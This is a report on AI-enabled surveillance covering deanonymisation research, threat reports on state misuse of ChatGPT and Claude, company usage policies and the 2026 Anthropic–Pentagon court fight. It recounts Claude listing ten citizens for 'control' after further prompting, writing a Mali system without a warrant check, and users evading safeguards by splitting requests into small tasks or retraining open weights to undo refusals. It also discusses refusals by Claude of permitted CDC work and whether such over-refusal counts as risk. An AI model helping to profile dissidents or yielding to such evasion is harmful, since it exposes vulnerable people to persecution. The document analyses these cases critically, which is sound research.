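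Anyone can now use their own computer to run models that are good at inferring personal information from text. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested models on 822 invented interviews based on public information about real people. The five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people, and two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. In the 2023 Reddit test, by contrast, the largest Llama 2 model, also open-weight, was well behind GPT-4, with a score of 66%.

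### How wrong matches multiply in a larger pool

A pool of 89,000 accounts is small compared with a large social network. Suppose that a system is looking for the owners of 1,000 anonymous accounts. It finds the right person for 500 of them, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will mistake any given stranger for the owner of a given account. (These rates are invented.) If it reports every convincing match, the results are:

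| Candidates | Right matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

The system is equally good at telling two people apart in every row, but wrong matches increase because a larger pool contains more strangers who resemble the target, such as other married engineers in Melbourne who keep bees. To get back to 98% precision with a million candidates, the system would have to cut its error rate to one in 100 million.

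In practice, an operator would demand more evidence before accepting a match, and so find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues measured this trade-off in the Hacker News test. At 90% precision, recall fell from 90% with ten candidates to 68.3% with 1,000 and 55.2% with 89,000, a drop of about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the trend continues, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. Nobody has tested pools of that size, and the trend could well change.

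All these figures assume that the right person is somewhere in the pool. A watcher with an anonymous account usually does not know this, and the system may then name a stranger when it should abstain. Precision depends on how often this happens:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi W + (1-\pi) F}$$

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool, and R is recall. W is the share of accounts with an owner in the pool for which the system names the wrong person, and F is the share of all other accounts for which it names anyone. Suppose R is 45% and both W and F are 0.5%. If every owner is in the pool, precision is 99%. Precision falls to 47% if one owner in 100 is in the pool, and to under 1% if only one in 10,000 is.

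Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, one version of their system could still find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This is possible, but their test was too small to establish it. To do that, the system could name the wrong person for only about one in every million accounts without a match, and the researchers tested it on just 5,000 such accounts. One wrong name among those would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%, so the estimate must come from a setting at which the system made no such mistakes. But a system that makes no mistakes in 5,000 attempts could still have a true error rate of up to about three in 5,000, which would put its precision below 2%.

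### Native languages and photographs

Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could infer people's native language from how they write in English. They gave it 1,100 essays from a language exam, 100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. GPT-4 identified the native language of 91.7% of the writers, compared with 9.1% for random guessing. Without a list of the 11 possible languages, it still identified 86.7% correctly.

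GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than an earlier system based on GPT-2, which had reached 89.0%. The bigger change is that GPT-4 needed only an instruction, while the earlier system had to be trained on essays whose writers' native languages were known.

Accuracy rose with the length of the text up to about 1,250 characters, or roughly 250 words. The models often refused to guess from fewer than 100 characters. A single short message may reveal little, but someone conducting surveillance could combine many messages by the same person. GPT-4 most often confused Hindi with Telugu, both languages of India, where people use English in many of the same ways.

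GPT-4 could also explain its answers, but not always correctly. In one case, it cited three spelling mistakes as signs that the writer was German, but one of them, "interest" misspelled as "interest", was not a mistake. Some governments already analyse asylum seekers' speech to check where they come from. A system with GPT-4's accuracy would be wrong about one person in 12, and an official who asked for its reasons might believe a false explanation without checking it.

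The exam essays may also contain clues unrelated to grammar, such as a student's praise for the food in Naples. *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025) uses 440 essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers to examine how far models rely on cultural references and national stereotypes. Relying on stereotypes would make a model less dependable for surveillance, because it is likely to misidentify people who don't fit them, such as an Italian who writes about Japanese food.

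Photographs can reveal where somebody was even without the location data that phones attach to them. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tests models on pictures from public collections and others that the researchers gathered. They removed the attached data and excluded pictures with famous landmarks or other obvious giveaways. Models that reason step by step could still work out where ordinary pictures were taken, even without the captions and other posts by the photographer that a real stalker would often have.

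The clues that help locate a picture can be mundane. *Where on Earth?* (2025), another test of models' ability to infer location, lists road markings, the style of signs and vegetation among the features its annotators checked. To limit the risk to privacy, the researchers included only pictures whose location somebody had already made public. Such pictures may well contain more clues than an ordinary snapshot of a living room.

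### People whose answers could be checked

Nearly all of this research shares a weakness, because researchers can check a guess only if they can find out the right answer. Someone who links their Hacker News account to their LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and has probably written more freely about their job and home town than a whistleblower would. Those details remain after researchers remove the link. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should apply better to other people, because a well-calibrated system would abstain when it had less information.

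Wen and Li's results suggest that a typical interview participant is much harder to identify than someone with a public profile. Their 822 invented interviews describe people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit under their own names, and the best models identified nearly half of them. The researchers also tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, but could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They may have made other correct guesses that they couldn't confirm, since nobody outside Anthropic has the list of participants.

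Models may also have seen the test material in training. Staab and colleagues checked for this by giving models the beginnings of 720 Reddit comments and asking for the rest. The models reproduced almost nothing except well-known jokes, web addresses and similar text. The researchers could not run this check on Claude. Lermen and colleagues think Reddit and Hacker News are probably in most training data but LinkedIn profiles are not. They also found that models did better when they reasoned for longer, which memory alone would not explain.

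In Wen and Li's test, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people without any web search, so memorized training data clearly contributed to the results. This makes no difference to someone monitoring a well-known person, but it means the results overstate the danger to people who aren't in the models' training data.

Researchers often use invented people because experiments on real ones could expose them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), for example, uses 525 synthetic conversations for ethical reasons. Invented text does not always make the task easier. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on synthetic examples that Staab and colleagues made, lower than on the real profiles. It is less clear whether invented people reveal as much as real ones do. Human judges could not tell Wen and Li's interviews from real ones, but that shows only that the style was convincing. About half of the facts the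 two researchers had collected about each person appeared in the interview, and a real person might reveal far fewer.

Using volunteers avoids this problem, but people who let a research app read their calendar and photos probably have less to hide than those who refuse. The people with most to fear from surveillance are presumably the least likely to take part. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that researchers still lack real-world data for studying this kind of inference and the defences against it.

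### Rewriting text to remove clues

The most obvious defence is to remove identifying details from text before anyone else sees it. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial Microsoft tool and deleted every place, organisation, date, age and similar detail that it found. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%.

The tool worked best on facts that people had stated openly. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest facts, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on facts of medium difficulty. One would expect this, because the tool deletes explicit names such as "Melbourne" but leaves in indirect clues such as the mention of a hook turn.

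Wen and Li tried stronger measures against models that could search the web. They first masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify. Of these interviews, 85.3% were still identified by at least one of several models, so a watcher with a single model would identify fewer. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, though some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also make the text less useful to honest readers.

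Telling the model to protect people's privacy had the largest effect, cutting accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But of the replies that withheld the name, 58% still described what set the person apart, and in 37% the model had already found the name during its search, so anyone with access to the search records could read it. This defence also depends on whoever runs the model to include the instruction, which a secret police force would not do.

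Some people send their questions to chat models through an intermediary that hides their identity from the provider, but the provider still sees what they write. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tests whether a provider could recognise users from this text, using more than 175,000 real conversations from over 25,000 users. Several tools that rewrite messages to disguise the writer's style or remove personal details made almost no difference to how often the researchers could link conversations to the people who wrote them.

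Better tools may help people protect their privacy. *RAT-Bench* (2026) compares 12 anonymisation tools and finds that those which look for names and places often struggle in Spanish and Chinese, whereas those built on language models transfer well. For photographs, *Not Where You Think* proposes altering a picture slightly before posting it, so that it looks much the same to people but models can infer less from it. These tools protect only what people run through them, not the years of comments they have already posted or the photos their friends put online. Websites could make large-scale matching harder by limiting how much data anyone can download, as Lermen and colleagues suggest, though this would not affect copies that already exist.

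### What a watcher could do with these abilities

These experiments support one of Schneier's claims, that models can do work that once needed people. Nico Dekens of ShadowDragon, a company that sells intelligence software, told MIT Technology Review that the models are "doing what a competent investigator would do". Lermen and colleagues similarly say that their system uses clues a skilled human would recognise, but finds them far more cheaply.

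GPT-4 profiled Reddit users for about four cents each in 2023, so profiling a million people would have cost about $40,000. Using an agent to try to find the names behind a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million. A watcher with a limited budget could therefore profile everyone first and try to name only the few who seemed interesting. Errors in the profiles would carry over into the second step, which could attach an innocent person's name to a false profile.

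The experiments also weaken one objection to Schneier's argument, namely that watchers cannot access people's conversations. Encryption does not protect posts on public forums, where millions of people discuss their health, politics and employers in the belief that nobody will connect their accounts to them.

These experiments test what models can do, but they don't show whether any government or company has tried to use them this way. Only evidence about actual operators can establish that. The researchers could usually check whether they had identified someone correctly, and they did nothing to the people they found. Someone using a model for surveillance would have no correct answers to check against and might act on a wrong match without ever discovering the mistake.

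## Disclosed attempts to use chat models for surveillance

Most public evidence of chat models being used for surveillance comes from the companies that make the models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about accounts they have banned for breaking their usage policies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024, a total that includes scams as well as surveillance.

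The cases differ in how much the model contributed. This section grades them as follows:

- **Request only:** the user asked for help with surveillance and got nothing useful.
- **Documents or code:** the model wrote or corrected something for a surveillance project, such as a sales pitch or a program.
- **Working system:** the model itself read or sorted data about people in an operation that was already running.

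Only a working system does what Schneier predicted, which is to replace the people who read.

### Sales pitches and proposals

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool would read posts on X, Facebook, Reddit and other sites, find calls for demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass its findings to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that these findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents who were monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

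One account had ChatGPT debug code for the tool. The code mostly specified a small version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, for the analysis. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool used OpenAI's models and does not know whether anyone ever ran it. The company reports no refusals in this case.

OpenAI thinks the users were in China partly because they wrote in Chinese and kept to mainland Chinese business hours. This evidence doesn't show that they worked for the government. A private company hoping to sell to the Chinese police would have used the same language and kept the same hours, and it would have had a reason to exaggerate what its product had done.

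OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes two similar cases. One user asked ChatGPT for promotional materials and project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social media sites for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another, probably connected to a Chinese government body, asked for a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people travelled, a term that is not defined. OpenAI does not say what ChatGPT wrote for either user, but it mentions no refusal. It could not confirm that either system exists.

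Other users wanted to investigate particular people. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not contain the answers. This may have been due more to what ChatGPT could find than to its safeguards, and a newer model that searches the web better might find the answers.

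### Refusals that did not end the work

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

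That campaign was propaganda, but the user's other status reports also describe monitoring and profiling critics of the government. According to these reports, 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. The first two are Chinese open-weight language models. YOLOv8 detects objects in images, so it belongs with the older video software that Stanley describes. OpenAI could not confirm the claims about these models, but it found online material that matched some of the user's other claims, such as fake obituaries for a living dissident.

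OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it. The answer resembles the partial answers that OpenAI trains its models to give to dangerous questions, but it may protect people less well here, because a police force that already has the posts may need help only with storing and sorting them.

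The users' vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system. For example, they asked for assessments of the risks from protests and petitions. OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

### Claude in Chinese security offices

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains much stronger evidence of working systems. It describes four surveillance operations in China, some of which used Claude every day.

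A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extract material from websites, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad. It also asked Claude for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote a manual so that colleagues could use the same method.

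In a linked case, someone at a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for coercive questioning, or monitoring their movements and messages. Anthropic describes the user as a student in one place and an academic in another. If the list was a training exercise, it may never have reached an officer who could act on it.

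Another Chinese operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterian leaders, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members. The files recorded scandals and anything else that officials could use as leverage. Anthropic linked the accounts to the state because the targets matched the priorities of China's religious affairs bodies and because one user claimed to be a state information security officer.

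Anthropic says that this work once occupied "many teams of analysts" and that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. If this is true, it is the best real example of Schneier's argument about labour. But Anthropic doesn't say how many analysts there were or how it knows this.

Volume mattered less in other cases. A contractor, probably working for Chinese government clients, had Claude score news articles by political sensitivity and turn them into official briefings. Claude processed 15 to 30 or more articles a day, which one clerk could have read, so it probably helped more with translating and formatting them than with reading them.

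In an operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, a user had Claude sort messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and look for people who might be vulnerable to pressure, including those with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. Claude then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the user did not speak, to recruit informants. It declined requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

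### Iran and the Gulf

Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units. It has high confidence that both were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies, partly because they responded to requests from senior officials. One unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. It also had Claude build a web interface for Arman, a system in which each person's file lists their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab marked "action".

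The other unit had Claude build a Firefox extension that posed as a guide to prayer times and collected the identities of social media users. According to Anthropic, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software.

A separate Iranian user had Claude design parts of a system that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Neither technique requires a language model, so this case shows only that Claude helped with the code.

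Private companies do this work too. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it connected to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and had it infer each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, and rate its confidence in each inference. Anthropic found the project at the pilot stage and saw no evidence that S2T had used the later stages of its system against real targets. Anthropic's findings have some outside support, because in 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a similar S2T product based on a leaked brochure.

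### Mali's Lakana 360

The largest system in Anthropic's report is Lakana 360, built for Mali's state intelligence service. A single consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, relied mainly on Claude for the engineering. The platform covers all three national mobile networks, with roughly 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls.

The system depends on a language model for the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Several other functions, such as recognising the same voice on different SIM cards and matching people against the national biometric register, do not need one. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, but at the consultant's request, Claude's software left out the check for a warrant before producing a dossier.

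Claude wrote software for the platform, but the platform uses a different language model, which runs on the service's own computers. Anthropic's ban therefore stopped the consultant from getting more programming help from Claude but did not affect the platform. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) also reports that the government deployed the platform with other models, but the article relies on Anthropic's report and an interview with the company, so it is not independent confirmation.

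### How the cases compare

The table grades each case by the most that a language model is known, or appears, to have done.

| Case | Grade | What is known about a working system |
|---|---|---|
| Funding of an X account and Mongolian petition | Request only | None |
| System for watching "key persons" | Documents or code, but only general advice | None |
| Qianyue assistant | Documents or code | Code named Llama; use unconfirmed |
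| Social media "probe" and Uyghur travel warnings | Probably documents or code | Existence unconfirmed |
| Chinese law enforcement status reports | Documents or code | User claimed local models; unconfirmed |
| Chinese police and state security reports | Working system | Claude produced daily reports |
| Religious affairs files | Working system | Claude produced files and daily digests |
| Iranian units | Working system and code | Claude analysed tweets; a unit used the Firefox extension |
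| S2T | Working system at pilot stage | No known use of later stages |
| Lakana 360 | Code from Claude; local model in a working system | Deployed in Mali |

Surveillance may have moved from proposals in 2025 to working systems in 2026, since the models became much better at running long tasks, but the cases from the two years come mostly from different companies. OpenAI called its October 2025 cases a "limited snapshot" of how such users work with AI. Some of the same offices may already have had working systems that used another company's model.

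### From a dossier to an arrest

The reports are good evidence of intent because they describe what users asked for and often whom they wanted to watch. A user who asks for a list of citizens to "control" makes the purpose clear. It is less certain whether the intent was a government's, a contractor's or a student's.

Effects are much harder to establish because a provider can see what a user typed and what the model replied, but not what an officer did next. Much of what it knows about results comes from reports that users wrote for their bosses or customers, and those users have reasons to exaggerate. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI described a Russian propaganda operation whose staff asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. One of the Iranian units claimed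 to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, and that figure may also be exaggerated.

Investigators can sometimes check claims about propaganda because it has to appear in public. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that the Russian staff said they had tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist, and that a Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. Surveillance usually leaves no public trace. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described the arrest of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but OpenAI's account does not show that a language model helped find her. Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, but Anthropic does not connect any of these cases to Lakana 360.

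Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. His description fits China and Iran, where most targets belonged to groups the state already watched, but it fits Mali less well because Lakana 360 collects data on almost everyone with a phone. None of the reports measures how many more people a government found, questioned or arrested because it had a language model.

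### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so counting them would not show how common surveillance is. Careful users are also harder to catch. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people in Iran, but its safeguards worked less consistently when he divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

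The published cases also lean towards governments that are hostile to the United States. This may be partly because OpenAI does not allow access from China, so a user there has already broken a rule and has to hide their location. OpenAI also presents its reports as a defence of "democratic AI" against authoritarian governments, which gives it a reason to publicise Chinese cases. An American or European police force that uses a model to sort people's messages under an ordinary contract is less likely to appear in these reports, so the absence of such cases is not evidence that this use doesn't happen.

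Classified use is even harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform approved for information up to "secret", according to Scientific American. Threat reports do not reveal what intelligence analysts do with it there. Anthropic later asked the Pentagon to rule out mass domestic surveillance of Americans, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. The request shows that the company was worried about this use, but not that it had happened.

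Because Llama is an open-weight model, Meta could not have seen whether anyone ran the Qianyue assistant on it. Klein told Axios that some users had switched to open models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans hindered them. The public knows about the local models in the Qianyue and Mali cases only because the people building those systems also asked ChatGPT or Claude for help with the code. As open-weight models get better at programming, people building such systems will have less reason to ask ChatGPT or Claude for that help.

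## Limits on surveillance use: company rules, refusal tests and the Pentagon dispute

OpenAI and Anthropic could ban the police units and contractors described in their threat reports because those customers had broken the companies' usage policies. But a usage policy is part of a contract, and a powerful customer can refuse to accept it. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, refused to accept Anthropic's. In 2026, two courts reached different results on whether the department could blacklist the company for insisting on its policy.

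### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic's general policy of September 2025 forbids customers from tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent, or picking out material for a government to censor. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids monitoring or profiling people through their private information without their authorisation. It also forbids social scoring and using personal traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

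Taken literally, a consent rule would prohibit ordinary detective work, since police follow suspects without their consent. All three companies allow for exceptions. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for national security and intelligence work, and Google may allow a forbidden use if substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

Anthropic agrees separate terms with some government customers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the terms for the Pentagon. By January 2026, these allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, though not of other people, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human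 decision.

### Tests of whether models refuse

Researchers seem to have tested refusals of surveillance requests far less than refusals of dangerous advice. CCDH, Common Sense Media and others have sent chat models thousands of prompts about suicide, drugs and violence and published the failure rates. One of the few published figures for surveillance comes from Anthropic, which reported that Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian man. Requests from a single user are not a random sample, and even with a random sample of ten, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

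Wen and Li's experiment on identifying interview participants is closer to a proper test, but the refusals they measured depended on an instruction to protect privacy, and a government would leave that instruction out.

Refusal of surveillance requests is also harder to test, because a hotel and a secret police bureau can ask for the same sorting task. A fair test would therefore give the model the same task with different explanations. Suppose a model gets 100 sorting tasks, each once from a hotel and once from a police bureau looking for dissidents. A model that refuses 90 of the police versions and five of the hotel versions can distinguish between the two uses, while one that refuses 90 of each is just cautious and of little use to the hotel.

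A version with no explanation would probably be the most revealing, because a careful customer would not give one. A model would presumably complete most of those tasks.

### Open-weight models and classified networks

Neither company rules nor refusal training can reliably stop someone who runs an open-weight model from using it for surveillance. Meta's terms for Llama forbid users to infer sensitive information about people without the legal right to do so, but Meta cannot check whether they comply. DeepSeek released R1 under a standard open-source licence that does not restrict how it is used. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also undo its refusal training by training it further on examples in which it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse.

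Once Anthropic supplies Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor for use on a classified network, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what anyone asks it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the software that produces them cannot block anything. The ban on mass surveillance therefore relied only on the customer's promise to follow it, and Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody had told it.

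The model's training is different because it shapes every reply whether or not the customer cooperates. This later became important in court.

### From the July 2025 contract to the blacklisting

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

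From December to March, Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the government would have little reason to treat Claude as essential if it considered Claude too dangerous to use.

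Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

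They did not reach a deal. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from eight other companies on classified networks for "lawful operational use", as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports. The eight are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI has said its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. Amodei had already dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just taken a customer from his company.

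### The arguments for each side

The Pentagon says the law and its own policies already bar mass surveillance of Americans, so it needs no further restriction from a supplier. A contractual restriction would either be redundant or let a private company limit what an elected government may lawfully do. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche, quoted by MeriTalk, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Congress and the courts can hold the Pentagon to account, but voters have no say in Anthropic's terms.

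Michael also raised a practical objection, telling the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. A commander under attack shouldn't have to wait for a company to answer the phone. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Michael's point is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because a search through millions of Americans' records can usually wait a day.

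Anthropic's best argument is that a "lawful" use standard permits too much. Legislators wrote the existing rules when reading and combining people's records took a lot of work. Amodei points out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a reliability problem that its manufacturer is well placed to judge.

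If the law already prohibited all the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to exclude, accepting the exclusion would have barely restricted the Pentagon further. The Pentagon's refusal could equally mean that it wanted to keep the option of such surveillance or that it objected to any supplier setting limits. At the February meeting, Hegseth objected that no vendor should hold a veto.

The weakness in Anthropic's position was that its ban covered only its own model. The Pentagon could get the same analysis from any of eight competitors, so one company's refusal could delay this use of AI but not prevent it. But because the Pentagon had these alternatives, Anthropic was not coercing the military by refusing. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

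### Two statutes and two rulings

The court dispute was about the designations, which shut Anthropic out of other companies' military contracts as well as its own. No one disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because Hegseth had used two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
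| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

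In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She held that the statute is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

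Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, also found procedural failures. The statute requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, but Lin found no sign in the record that he had. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April, it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued, because it did not want to manage the military's access to AI during the war with Iran. It weighed this concern against what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

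The September ruling depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that it must mean something hostile because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority read it as "arrange, operate, or control", which made the company's motives irrelevant, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute required malicious intent, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

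Because the statutes differ, the two courts could both be right about what a supply chain risk is. Their conclusions about free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. The majority in Washington found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation, and thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

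It is unclear whether the Pentagon would still have made the designation if Anthropic had refused quietly. Michael's memo, which gives the official reasons, supports both answers. According to the memo, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin gave weight to the fact that the Pentagon had accepted restrictions on Claude for two years without calling them a security risk. This is good evidence that the restrictions alone did not worry the Pentagon, though its needs may have changed as it used Claude more widely and a war approached.

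Neither court decided whether AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans is lawful, or whether a ban on it is a good idea.

### Refusals as evidence of risk

The D.C. Circuit's treatment of Claude's refusals is the most important part of its ruling for other AI companies. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The government presented these refusals as evidence that Claude might also refuse during a military operation and that people could die as a result. It also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate Claude's terms. Steptoe reports that the majority found the government's concern reasonable.

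The CDC evidence is weak. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Lin found that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Questions about dangerous diseases are also a well-known cause of over-refusal. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, objects that the court counted the refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them.

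The general worry is more reasonable, because a model's training can lead it to refuse in situations that nobody anticipated, and the customer may find out only when it most needs the model. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, which should catch many such problems but cannot catch all of them.

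However, this reasoning applies to every chat model, since all the major developers train their models to refuse some requests. According to a legal note published by Mondaq, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can now count as "manipulation" if they might disrupt the government's work. This gives companies that sell to the Pentagon a reason to remove refusals from their government models, including any that might hinder surveillance. The ruling therefore discourages training like Claude's, which was the only one of Anthropic's limits that could work on a classified network without the customer's cooperation.

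### Events since the September ruling

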